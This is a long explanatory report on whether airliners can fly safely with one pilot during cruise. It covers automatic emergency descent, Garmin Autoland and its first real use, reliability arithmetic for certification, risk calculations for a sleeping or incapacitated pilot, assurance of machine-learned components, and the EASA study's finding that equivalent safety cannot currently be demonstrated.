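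The Helios pilots' last transmission ended nearly eight minutes after the horn began. By one estimate in the report, the cabin eventually reached the pressure found at 24,000 feet. Someone suddenly deprived of oxygen at 25,000 feet has two to three minutes of useful consciousness. The pilots had longer, but lack of oxygen may already have been dulling their thinking while they tried to diagnose the fault.

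The autopilot levelled the aircraft off at 34,000 feet and followed the route in the flight management system. Over Athens, the aircraft flew the path of an approach, then the path for an abandoned landing, and then entered a holding pattern, all without descending. It probably stayed at that altitude because nobody had selected a lower one.

Controllers had been calling without an answer since 06:30 UTC. At 08:24 two fighters reached the aircraft, and one of their pilots later saw an empty captain's seat and a person slumped over the controls on the other side. At 08:49 a flight attendant who held a commercial pilot's licence entered the cockpit. The left engine ran out of fuel about a minute later, and the right engine ten minutes after that. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the attendant's Mayday calls, but he never transmitted them by radio. The aircraft crashed at 09:03, and everyone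 aboard died.

The automation kept the aircraft fully under control for almost two and a half hours after the pilots' last transmission. The people on board needed the aircraft to descend, but nobody had set the automation to do that. An aircraft can therefore still be lost if its automation only holds it steady.

### Three functions that act without a pilot

**Automatic emergency descent** covers cases like Helios 522, in which nobody decided to descend. It became standard on the A350-1000 in 2018. According to Airbus (2018), the function first alerts the pilots when cabin pressure falls below a limit. If they do not react within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and takes the aircraft down to a safe altitude. The function avoids high terrain, and pilots can also start the descent with a button.

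The wait uses up at least half of the 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The wait also depends on what counts as a reaction. The Helios pilots reacted to the horn by trying to disconnect the autopilot and pull back the thrust levers, as they would have done on the runway. If any input could cancel the countdown, a confused crew might delay the descent they needed.

A faulty sensor could also prevent an automatic descent. ATSB (2023) investigated a flight on which an alert warned of low cabin pressure while the pressure display looked normal. The computer controlling cabin pressure could not detect that its own sensor had failed, and the display used the same false readings. Airbus's procedure required pilots to act on the alert alone, but this crew looked for confirmation and put on their masks only after about seven minutes. A descent system that relied on that sensor would not have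 started the descent.

**Automatic collision avoidance** determines whether to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their commands so that one climbs and the other descends. On many airliners a pilot then flies the manoeuvre. Rutten and colleagues assume that the autopilot would do this on an eMCO aircraft, and Airbus' *Safety Innovations* already lists such a function. The function works only when the autopilot is engaged, so a fault that disconnects the autopilot, as on Air France 447, would remove this protection as well.

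**Emergency landing systems** go furthest. Garmin Autoland, for small aircraft, chooses an airport and lands there. Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, describes how it works:

1. Anyone aboard can start it with a button. It also starts by itself after an emergency descent for lost cabin pressure, after a spell of unstable flight, or when the pilot has touched nothing for a set time. An automatic start leaves about two minutes in which to cancel.
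2. It transmits an emergency code, announces a Mayday by radio and flies straight and level for 25 seconds unless terrain is close. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this pause gives controllers time to move other traffic.
3. It ranks the airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of its remaining fuel if that is shorter. Weather, wind and runway length all count.
4. It flies to the chosen airport, descends and lands, using satellite navigation and an altimeter that measures height above the ground by radio.
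5. It brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Autoland has many gaps. It takes no account of other aircraft and does not follow collision-avoidance commands, so the other aircraft's collision-avoidance system may have to reverse its own command mid-manoeuvre. It cannot abandon a landing if the runway is blocked, and older versions of its software may pick a closed runway. A range of 200 nautical miles would also be too short to find a destination in mid-ocean, where Autoland would announce every five minutes that it was searching for one.

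None of the three functions can put out an engine fire or restore lost airspeed readings.

### Autoland's first emergency

*More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use of the system in a real emergency since authorities first certified it in May 2020.

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 was flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their masks, and the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely. Garmin confirmed the landing. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely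 with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes a statement from the American regulator confirming that the system had activated.

Neither pilot was incapacitated. They decided to leave the system engaged because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why they had lost cabin pressure. They also cited its "all-or-nothing" design, which did not let them keep the parts they wanted and do the rest themselves. They watched it throughout, ready to take over.

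Autoland meanwhile announced by radio, wrongly, that the pilot was incapacitated. The tower controller responded sensibly, treating the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, clearing it to land on any runway and holding other traffic away. This did no harm, but on an eMCO flight a similar message could lead controllers to stop calling a pilot who had just woken up and needed their help.

The landing shows that the whole sequence can work outside a test. However, two conscious pilots were at the controls and could have caught a mistake, so the landing doesn't establish how the system would have done without them.

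### How far airliners have got

Airliners have been able to land automatically for decades, but a pilot has to choose the airport, set up the approach and extend the landing gear and flaps. If no pilot were fit to fly, an automated system would have to do all of this too. In 2023, Airbus tested automatic emergency diversion on an A350 test aircraft in a research project called DragonFly.

RESPONSE, a European project led by Collins Aerospace, is at a much earlier stage. CORDIS's *REduced or Single Pilot Operation iNcapacitation Safety Enhancement* covers its work up to August 2025. The partners are designing digital assistants for the cockpit and air traffic controllers that would together help a single-pilot airliner return safely to land. At that point, they were building prototypes that deal with an aircraft failure and planning experiments on detecting mental fatigue. The project aims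 for the second of nine technology readiness levels, at which engineers have a concept but not yet a product.

### Hold course, descend, divert or land

| What the aircraft does | When it fits | What can go wrong | What may surprise the waking pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds course | The aircraft is healthy but nobody responds | It uses up fuel or flies into a storm | Everything looks normal, but the nearest airport is now out of reach |
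| Descends | The cabin has lost pressure | It meets traffic below and burns more fuel | The aircraft is low, perhaps off its route, and can't reach the destination |
| Diverts | Fuel or weather will not wait for a pilot | It heads for a closed or unsuitable airport | The FMS holds a route that neither pilot agreed to |
| Lands | Nobody has responded at all | Something is blocking the runway | The aircraft is close to the ground, with seconds to decide whether to interfere |

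The aircraft may be unable even to hold course by itself. For eMCO, Rutten and colleagues require that an autopilot remain available after a system failure, but on both Air France 447 and Qantas 72 the autopilot disconnected when it received faulty data.

An automatic descent can also create problems for the pilot. By default, Garmin's emergency descent turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and levels off at 15,000 feet, although manufacturers can change both settings. A pilot who woke at that altitude without a mask would have sleep inertia and too little oxygen to think clearly, and the aircraft would be off its original heading.

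#### When holding course stops being safe

An aircraft with a healthy cabin and plenty of fuel can wait for its pilot, but only up to a point. Suppose the only usable airport lies directly behind, so that each minute of waiting costs two minutes of fuel. Ignoring wind, the longest the aircraft can wait is

*t = (F − R − D) / 2*

where F is the flying time left in the tanks, R is the reserve that must remain on landing, and D is the time back to the airport from the present position. With 180 minutes of fuel, a 30-minute reserve and an airport 60 minutes behind, the aircraft can wait 45 minutes. A pilot who is ready after 20.5 minutes has time to think about the decision. One who needs 48 minutes is three minutes too late.

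A sensible system would therefore hold course while it tried to wake someone, and turn back by itself only when the time ran out. It would have to recalculate that time limit after an emergency descent, because a jet burns more fuel per mile at low altitude.

#### Act first or wake first?

The aircraft can sound the alarm as it acts, so it never has to delay waking anyone. Designers instead have to choose how long it should wait for an answer before acting.

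Waiting more than a few seconds is dangerous when the cabin loses pressure. When a pilot stops responding in an aircraft that is working normally, the danger of a short wait is a needless diversion. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, an aircraft that diverted on every alarm without waiting for an answer would divert needlessly on about one segment in seven. Garmin's two-minute wait suits a small aircraft close to airports. An airliner over an ocean could wait much longer before leaving its route, provided it kept sounding the alarm.

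An early automatic action can surprise the pilot. Rutten and colleagues warn that a sudden collision-avoidance manoeuvre could interrupt whatever a lone pilot was doing, with no colleague to help sort out the confusion. A pilot who was asleep knows even less about what happened. If the aircraft has climbed 500 feet by itself, the display should show which function caused the climb, whether it has finished and what the autopilot will do next.

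#### Should a groggy pilot be able to override it?

Garmin lets a pilot cancel Autoland at any moment with the autopilot disconnect button, which protects against mistakes by the system. The captain of Qantas 72 briefly had no way to override his aircraft's automation when it made a mistake.

People who have just woken, or who are short of oxygen, can be confident and wrong. The Greek report on Helios lists overconfidence among the effects of oxygen shortage. A pilot who woke in a steep dive might well pull the nose up, as the co-pilot of Air France 447 did, and stop an emergency descent that was saving everyone aboard. The aircraft also can't easily detect whether the person moving the controls is conscious, because an unconscious body can push them just as firmly. Rutten and colleagues require some means of stopping an incapacitated pilot from interfering.

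Blocking the pilot completely would be worse, because the system might be wrong and the pilot could not correct it. It is probably better to let the pilot override the system but make this hard to do by accident. The first press of the button could briefly display what the aircraft is doing and why, and a second press could hand over control. In a dive or close to the ground, two presses would take too long, so a firm, sustained pull on the stick should still give the pilot control immediately.

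The pilot should also be able to change one decision without cancelling the rest, which the King Air's pilots could not do. For instance, the pilot should be able to choose a different airport while the system continues to fly.

If the pilot takes over and then falls asleep again, the automation should re-engage. But doing so automatically could surprise a pilot who is awake and merely sitting still, so the system would have to announce the change first and give the pilot an easy way to refuse.

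### When the aircraft does not know where it is

All of these functions depend on the automation detecting that something is wrong. Rutten and colleagues consider a failure hardest to detect when it triggers no warning and produces data within the normal range. Their example is **spoofing**, in which someone transmits false satellite-navigation signals and the receiver calculates a wrong position. Crews have regularly reported spoofing around conflict zones since 2023.

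Jamming is easier to deal with than a false signal, because the receiver can report that it has lost the signal. According to the American notice on the 2020 versions of Autoland, an aircraft without GPS flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. A convincing false signal would not trigger this precaution. Autoland also uses satellite navigation to stay on the centreline after touchdown, and a sideways error of 30 metres is enough to miss a runway 45 metres wide.

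A false position could undermine the other safeguards too. A detector designed to catch an aircraft straying from its route, as the Batik Air flight did, would not trigger, because the autopilot would keep the false position on the planned route while the aircraft itself was off it. An emergency descent that relied on satellite position and a stored map to avoid mountains could take the aircraft into one.

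The best defence against a false satellite signal is to compare the satellite position with one from an independent source. Over land, radio beacons and controllers' radar can reveal the error. Over an ocean, the main check is inertial navigation, which typically drifts by no more than a mile or two an hour. That is accurate enough to hold a course for the 48 minutes of the slow case, but far too inaccurate for a landing. The comparison has to use the inertial position alone, because many aircraft blend it with the satellite position, and a false signal that drifts slowly could shift the blended position too.

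An aircraft that detects the two positions drifting apart should therefore keep to its inertial course and wake a pilot before it needs an airport. If no pilot wakes, it should choose a runway with radio guidance beams, which airliners can already follow to touchdown without satellites. The system would have to select and tune in to those beams itself, which pilots do today.

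## Testing whether automation can be trusted without a human monitor

An aircraft may be able to descend, divert and land without a pilot, but an evaluator still has to decide how far to rely on these functions. Almost all experience with them comes from flights where a pilot was awake and could step in.

### Trust that matches what the automation can do

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call trust **calibrated** when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much tend to rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little tend to leave it off when it would help.

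In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two errors people make with automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting useful automation, often because of false alarms. Lee and See's example is some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

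A pilot who is awake can adjust this trust during the flight, for instance by watching the autopilot more closely near a storm. A sleeping pilot can't, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how much to rely on the automation. A single overall judgment would be too coarse, since Lee and See recommend trust that is specific to each function and to the circumstances. An evaluator might trust an autopilot to hold altitude on a calm night but not to find a way around thunderstorms.

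They also distinguish three grounds for trusting a system: how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. Decades of safe flights are evidence only of performance. An autopilot designed for a cockpit with an alert pilot is being used outside its intended purpose when nobody is watching it, however good its record.

### Why smooth flights prove so little

Automation and pilots together produced the safety record of cruise flight, so the accident rate alone does not show how often the automation fails. Suppose a fleet has one accident in 10 million hours of cruise. If the automation handled the rest of those hours without help, it failed once in 10 million hours. But if the pilots resolved 999 of every 1,000 situations that it could not handle, it failed about once in 10,000 hours.

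To test whether automation can be trusted without a monitor, an evaluator has to count the times when a pilot was needed. If an autopilot disconnects and the pilot re-engages it ten seconds later, the flight doesn't appear in the accident statistics, but it is a failure in a test of whether the aircraft could have managed alone. Flight recorders capture the disconnection, but finding out what would have happened if nobody had responded usually takes a simulation. Some interventions will prove unnecessary or harmful, as on Air France 447, and the evaluator should not count those against the automation.

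### What certification promises

European certification rules classify a failure by its effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit | Can exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Remote | 1 in 100,000 or less |
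| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious injury or death for a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion or less |

The limit of one in a billion applies separately to each kind of catastrophic failure. Regulators wanted system faults to cause no more than about one serious accident in 10 million flight hours, and they assumed that roughly 100 kinds of failure on an aircraft could cause one.

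These classes are defined for an aircraft with a crew. Roelen and colleagues point out that designers usually assume the pilots will recognise a failure, interpret it correctly, plan a response and have time to carry it out. When nobody is on watch, the aircraft's systems have to do all of this. An autopilot disconnection that is "major" with an alert pilot could be "catastrophic" without one, and the permitted rate would then be 10,000 times lower. So certifying an aircraft for flight with two pilots does not establish that it is safe with none, even for 40 minutes.

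#### What redundancy can and cannot do

Engineers reach such low probabilities mainly through redundancy. Suppose three computers vote on each output, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If their errors are independent, the probability is about

*3 × p² = 3 × (0.000001)² = 3 in a trillion*

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), accept this reasoning for hardware that wears out, if the computers have separate housings and power supplies. They reject it for design errors, because three copies of one program will produce the same error at the same moment.

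Having separate teams write different programs for the same job is a limited remedy, because the programs can still fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. People who solve the same problem tend to have trouble with the same parts of it.

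Testing can easily miss joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of continuous testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

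Authorities therefore also regulate how engineers develop software, an approach known as **design assurance**. For the most critical functions, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements, and test each decision in the program thoroughly. This finds many errors, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

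### Three billion hours without a failure

If a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

*P = e^(−λn)*

A failure-free test is evidence against high failure rates, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed. To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level, set P to 0.05 and solve for λ:

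*λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n*

Testing for 3,000 hours without a failure supports a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 hours. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would need 750 years to reach that total, and engineers could hardly count the hours flown before a major software change.

Even if the filter fault behind Qantas 72's dives had never affected a flight, the 28 million hours flown by the A330 and A340 would have supported only the claim that the fault affects a flight at most once in about nine million hours.

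Butler and Finelli used a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies under test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Repairing the software as errors appear does not solve the problem either. Each remaining error tends to be rarer than the last, so it takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the errors in six experimental programs and extended it to the target reliability. To reach that target in one program, engineers would have had to remove 23 errors, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but testing would be impractical even if the trend were considerably better.

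In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest". Much flight software may still be far more reliable than anyone can prove by testing.

#### Functions that are easier to test

The limit is severe for software that controls the aircraft continuously, because such software processes new inputs ten or more times a second. Some functions that an unmonitored aircraft needs act much less often. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach their target. They set this case aside because few real-time systems resemble it, but choosing a diversion airport is fairly similar.

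The quality of the test cases limits what such tests can show. Engineers would have to generate realistic combinations of weather, fuel and failures. Somebody would then have to decide whether each answer was right, and even experts may disagree, as the crews in the A350 simulator did.

An emergency function can also be useful without being nearly perfect, because it has to work only when something else has already gone wrong. Evaluators can therefore count emergencies instead of flight hours. Garmin Autoland has one recorded success in a real emergency, which rules out only success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence. A simulator programme could realistically aim for about 300 successes in a row, which would support a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence level.

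### A risk calculation

How reliable the automation has to be depends on how often the aircraft is unmonitored. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) reports 39 medical incapacitations in about 85.7 million flight hours between 1993 and 1998, a rate of 0.45 per million hours.

That rate is for a whole crew, so the rate for one pilot should be lower. But DeJohn and colleagues found only 11 partial impairments, which should be at least as common as full incapacitations, and they suspect that pilots did not report many others. Roelen and colleagues cite estimates by age for sudden, complete incapacitation. These range from about one in a billion per hour, at the low end for pilots under 45, to one in a million, at the high end for those aged 55 to 64. One in a million per hour is therefore a cautious round number for the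 rate at which a pilot collapses.

Suppose further that an eMCO segment lasts 2.5 hours, that the aircraft is unmonitored for 40 minutes after the pilot collapses, and that a situation the automation can't handle arises once in 10,000 hours. The last number is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate. The calculation is

*(2.5 × 1/1,000,000) × (40/60 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1.7 in 10 billion per segment*

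Now suppose that the lone pilot falls asleep unnoticed for 40 minutes on one segment in 100:

*(1/100) × (40/60 × 1/10,000) ≈ 6.7 in 10 million per segment*

| | Pilot collapses | Pilot falls asleep unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Segments with an unmonitored interval | 2.5 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of an unmanageable situation in those 40 minutes | 6.7 in 100,000 | 6.7 in 100,000 |
| Chance of both, per segment | 1.7 in 10 billion | 6.7 in 10 million |
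| Average time between such events if airlines fly 500 segments a day | About 33,000 years | About 8 years |

In this example, sleep contributes 4,000 times as much risk as collapse because it happens 4,000 times as often. A safety case that covered heart attacks thoroughly but left out the lone pilot falling asleep would omit nearly all of the risk.

Not every such event would destroy the aircraft, but if each one did, the result for sleep would be about 270 times the catastrophic limit per flight hour. To meet the limit, situations the automation could not handle could arise at most once every 2.7 million hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim would take eight million hours of cruise in which no pilot was needed. This test is demanding but not unreasonable, since the thousand aircraft in the earlier example would fly that many hours in two years. The alternative is to keep the pilot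 awake, and if an operator could prevent 99 of every 100 unnoticed sleeps, such situations could arise 100 times as often without raising the risk.

A fair comparison needs the same calculation for today's crews. If two pilots on watch each independently fell asleep on one segment in 100, both would be asleep at the same time on at most one in 10,000. The risk of having no pilot awake would then be at least 100 times lower than with one pilot. But two pilots who have worked the same night are likely to be tired at the same time, as the Batik Air pilots were, so the advantage of a second pilot is probably smaller.

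### When one cause does both kinds of harm

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the pilot's incapacitation and the emergency are independent. Sometimes they have the same cause.

DeJohn and colleagues describe a Boeing 727 that lost cabin pressure at 33,000 feet after its flight engineer accidentally switched off part of the air supply while a valve was open. The flight engineer and the captain both lost consciousness. The first officer put on an oxygen mask and made an emergency descent, and the other two recovered. Under eMCO, the captain would have been alone on watch and the first officer might have been asleep. The loss of pressure would have disabled the only monitor when the aircraft needed to make an emergency descent.

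This was one flight out of the 38 in the study on which a pilot was fully incapacitated. Suppose that one collapse in 40 has a cause that also demands immediate action. The chance per segment is then

*(2.5 / 1,000,000) × (1/40) ≈ 6 in 100 million*

This is nearly 400 times the figure for independent events. If the aircraft had an automatic descent system that worked 99 times in 100, the chance would fall to about 6 in 10 billion, which is still almost four times the figure for independent events. One flight is a very weak basis for estimating a rate, but it is enough to show that multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent can give a figure that is far too low.

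Smoke is harder to deal with than lost pressure. It can incapacitate the pilot on watch, and the fire can damage wiring the automation depends on. Roelen and colleagues add that the resting pilot may reach the cockpit late if no portable breathing equipment is at hand. They want eMCO aircraft to deal automatically with fires in the engines, the cargo hold and the electronics bay.

An emergency can also cause the incapacitation. Roelen and colleagues give the example of a pilot who has an anxiety attack because a system has failed. The failure ends the eMCO segment and brings the other pilot back, who may not immediately notice that the pilot at the controls is incapacitated.

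The accident record also suggests that shared causes matter more than coincidences. Roelen and colleagues list incapacitation accidents in two-pilot airliners, and in each one either a single cause disabled both pilots, as on Helios 522, or a pilot committed suicide. In neither kind of accident did the second pilot provide the independent protection that the arithmetic assumes.

For each possible cause of failure, an evaluator should list everything it could disable. Smoke, for example, might incapacitate the pilot on watch, disable the autopilot and the camera that monitors that pilot, and block the way from the bunk to the cockpit. Protections that the same cause could disable should count as one.

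### What changes when the system has learned its behaviour

The programmer of a conventional flight system can point to the line of code that makes it descend. In a machine-learning system such as a neural network, engineers instead adjust a large set of internal numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples, and nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in full.

Neural networks undermine the usual design assurance. Engineers can trace a requirement such as "detect a sleeping pilot" to the network as a whole, but not to particular numbers inside it. Even if the code that runs the network has no errors, the network can give wrong answers because of faults in its training examples.

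The other difficulty is unfamiliar inputs. Suppose engineers train a camera system to recognise sleep from pilots' faces, and it then monitors someone with a drooping eyelid under dim red light. If the training examples included nobody like this, the network will still produce an answer, possibly with high confidence. By the 3/n rule, a system that judged 300,000 recordings without an error probably has an error rate below one in 100,000 on similar recordings, but that bound doesn't apply to faces or lighting missing from the test.

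Designers can avoid the problem where a simple rule can replace machine learning. For instance, an emergency descent can start when cabin pressure falls below a limit. A drowsiness camera or a system that finds a runway by sight would probably need learning. A simpler conventional program could check such a system's output and take over when it was implausible, but the aircraft would be only as safe as that check.

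#### The state of the European rules

EASA is still writing its rules for such systems, which it sorts into four levels by their relationship to the human user. Level 0 systems process information that has no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems can decide and act under human oversight. Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

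An unmonitored interval is hard to classify under this scheme. A learned system flying the aircraft under a pilot's supervision would be at Level 2, but if the pilot fell asleep, it would in effect be at Level 3. An applicant for eMCO should therefore have to meet the stricter Level 3 requirements from the start.

In March 2024 EASA published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 that develops "learning assurance", a counterpart of design assurance for systems that learn from data. In November 2025 it moved toward formal rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026,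 and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

Level 3 is further behind. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on draft guidance that covers it for the first time, along with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The agency said such applications could lead to operations in which the human user is "not present". As of September 2026, a manufacturer that wanted a learned system to fly without a monitor could consult the draft guidance, but no rules had been proposed for that case.

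The cockpit systems on show at EASA's conference that month were designed for more modest tasks. One finalist in its competition, FOR-DEC AI, helps crews organise information and compare options, and its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions. Such a system could help a lone pilot, but it could not take over while that pilot slept.

### The evidence to ask for

Anyone who has to judge whether a flight may be left to its automation should ask the applicant for the following.

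1. **A count of the times pilots were needed.** It should come from ordinary cruise flights on the same aircraft type and software, and include problems that the pilots resolved within seconds. The applicant should explain how analysts decided which interventions were necessary.

2. **A new classification of failures.** For each failure, engineers should assume that no pilot responds for the longest credible unmonitored interval. Any failure that becomes catastrophic on that assumption needs a new safeguard or a much lower probability.

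3. **A measured rate of unintended sleep.** An overnight simulator trial with lone pilots could supply it. To support a rate below one segment in 100 with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 300 segments without a single sleep.

4. **Detector results for people the developers had never tested.** The applicant should report missed sleeps and false alarms separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide either.

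5. **Takeover times for pilots who were really asleep.** An average is not enough. The slowest pilots determine how long the aircraft has to manage alone, and a pilot who is back in the seat but makes a poor decision has not taken over successfully.

6. **Simulations in which nobody helps.** An independent team should choose the failures, without telling the designers in advance, and leave the aircraft alone for the whole interval. The tests should include false sensor data that trigger no warning, and combinations such as a cabin leak with a failed pressure sensor.

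7. **An analysis of shared causes.** It should list the sensors, power supplies, software and parts of the aircraft that supposedly separate safeguards have in common. Wherever the safety case multiplies two probabilities, the applicant should justify treating them as independent.

8. **The limits of every learned component.** The applicant should describe the training data and the conditions in which the component is meant to work, and demonstrate what happens outside them. "A pilot will notice" is not an acceptable answer for an unmonitored interval.

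9. **The same calculation for two pilots.** It should use the same aircraft, routes and hours of the night, and give a range for each uncertain number. If the conclusion changes within those ranges, the applicant has not yet shown that the new operation is as safe as the old one.

10. **A trial with a second pilot awake.** One pilot would fly alone while the other watched and intervened only when necessary. Before the trial, the applicant and the authority should agree on how many interventions would end it, so that nobody can explain them away afterwards.

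## What regulators, manufacturers and pilots have concluded

Manufacturers, regulators and pilots have argued about eMCO for years without most of this evidence. In June 2025, the study that EASA commissioned concluded against the manufacturers for lack of proof that eMCO was safe, although no one had shown it to be dangerous.

### The case for flying the cruise with one pilot

Supporters of eMCO claim that cruise is quiet, automation is reliable, longer rest leaves pilots fresher, and long flights would need fewer pilots.

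Manufacturers told Rutten and colleagues that one pilot can fly long stretches of the cruise with existing cockpit automation. International federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) disagree. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which they submitted to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, in August 2025, they argue that weather, passengers, equipment and politics can all change during a flight, and that two pilots adapt better than one. The manufacturers answer that the lone pilot can end the single-pilot segment and call for help. That works if a passenger's condition worsens slowly, but not if the cabin suddenly loses pressure.

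EASA partly agrees that automation is reliable, and says new technology has made aircraft systems more resilient and supports pilots better. The three federations reply that relying more on automation also brings new errors in design, installation and programming. Manufacturers say an eMCO aircraft would have additional systems, such as one that monitors the pilot, but the claim that automation is reliable would then depend on equipment the researchers had no chance to assess.

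AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reports Airbus and Dassault's argument that longer rest makes pilots fresher, and adds that solo pilots would have to meet higher standards of experience and health. The federations object that sleep in flight is often poor, especially outside a pilot's normal sleeping hours. They also cite EASA's research as evidence that the pilot left alone becomes more tired. The A320 study can't support that claim because it had no two-pilot crew for comparison.

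Rutten and colleagues could not say whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested. The answer depends partly on which crews it replaces. Two pilots flying without relief today can take only short naps, so eMCO would give them more chance to sleep. But on the longest routes it would replace crews of three or four, who already sleep in turns. Those pilots would get longer rests only by also spending hours alone at the controls.

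**Long flights would need fewer pilots.** Airbus and Dassault present this as an answer to pilot shortages. Reducing a crew from three to two would cut the number of pilots on a flight by a third, and reducing it from four to two would cut the number by half.

Rutten and colleagues found almost no economic benefit. They went through an airline's costs, from fuel to uniforms, and concluded that eMCO would change hardly any of them except training. Someone would also have to pay for the new cockpit systems. They found so little benefit because they assumed that European limits on flight time would stay the same. If two pilots may not fly for longer than they do now, they can't take over the flights that need three or four. The saving therefore depends on regulators also relaxing those limits, and Rutten and colleagues found no sign that they plan to. The federations predict that eMCO would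 raise airlines' costs, but they give no figures.

### How the EASA study compared one pilot with two

Rutten and colleagues first described how two pilots manage a flight today, then went through 25 scenarios and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. Some scenarios were routine, such as the briefing before a rest or a call to air traffic control, and others were emergencies. The evidence came from the two simulator studies, a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry and published research.

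A fuel leak shows how the method worked. The pilot may learn of the leak from an alert, from an imbalance between the tanks, or by noticing that the fuel is running down too quickly, and may not know at first where the leak is. Once the pilot has confirmed it, the procedure typically requires landing as soon as possible. Under eMCO, one person would have to diagnose the leak and start the diversion while the other woke up, with nobody to check either decision. Rutten and colleagues concluded that eMCO could be as safe here as having two pilots on duty only if an aircraft system or a procedure provided that check. They reached the same conclusion for engine failures, storms on the route and sudden airspace closures.

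Some scenarios revealed smaller practical problems. Turbulence can arrive without warning, so the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for the whole segment, unable to stand up and stretch. Nobody has studied whether sitting still for this long would increase pilots' risk of blood clots. Some cargo flights also carry no cabin crew to visit the pilot.

The project's original framework included a separate scenario for unreliable air data, but the final report omits it from its comparison of one pilot with two. False air data readings disconnected the autopilot on both Air France 447 and Qantas 72.

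Overall, Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They gave five main reasons.

| Problem | What two pilots on duty provide today | Why the researchers were not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | A colleague in the next seat who is likely to notice | Known devices are slower or less accurate, especially when incapacitation is partial |
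| Fatigue | Company, and someone to notice drowsiness | Cabin crew can visit but cannot watch the pilot continuously |
| Sleep inertia | A second pilot who is already awake | Nobody knows which decisions a newly woken pilot can safely make |
| Cross-checking | A colleague who catches slips and questions decisions | Computers could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision |
| Physical needs | One pilot can leave while the other flies | Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, and a segment can last two and a half |

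#### Missing proof or proof of danger?

The verdict doesn't mean eMCO would be less safe. Manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems that would support handover briefings, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. Manufacturers had also promised equipment to monitor the pilot, but had not explained what it would consist of or what it could detect.

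Manufacturers had opportunities to disclose their safeguards. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer among those the project consulted, along with pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers and regulators. Manufacturers may have had good commercial reasons for keeping unfinished designs secret, but regulators can't take into account safeguards they haven't seen.

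Better equipment could change the findings on incapacitation and cross-checking, but it would do less about sleep inertia or an urgent need for the toilet. Manufacturers would probably have to address those by changing the procedure, for example by shortening the segments, which would also shorten the resting pilot's break.

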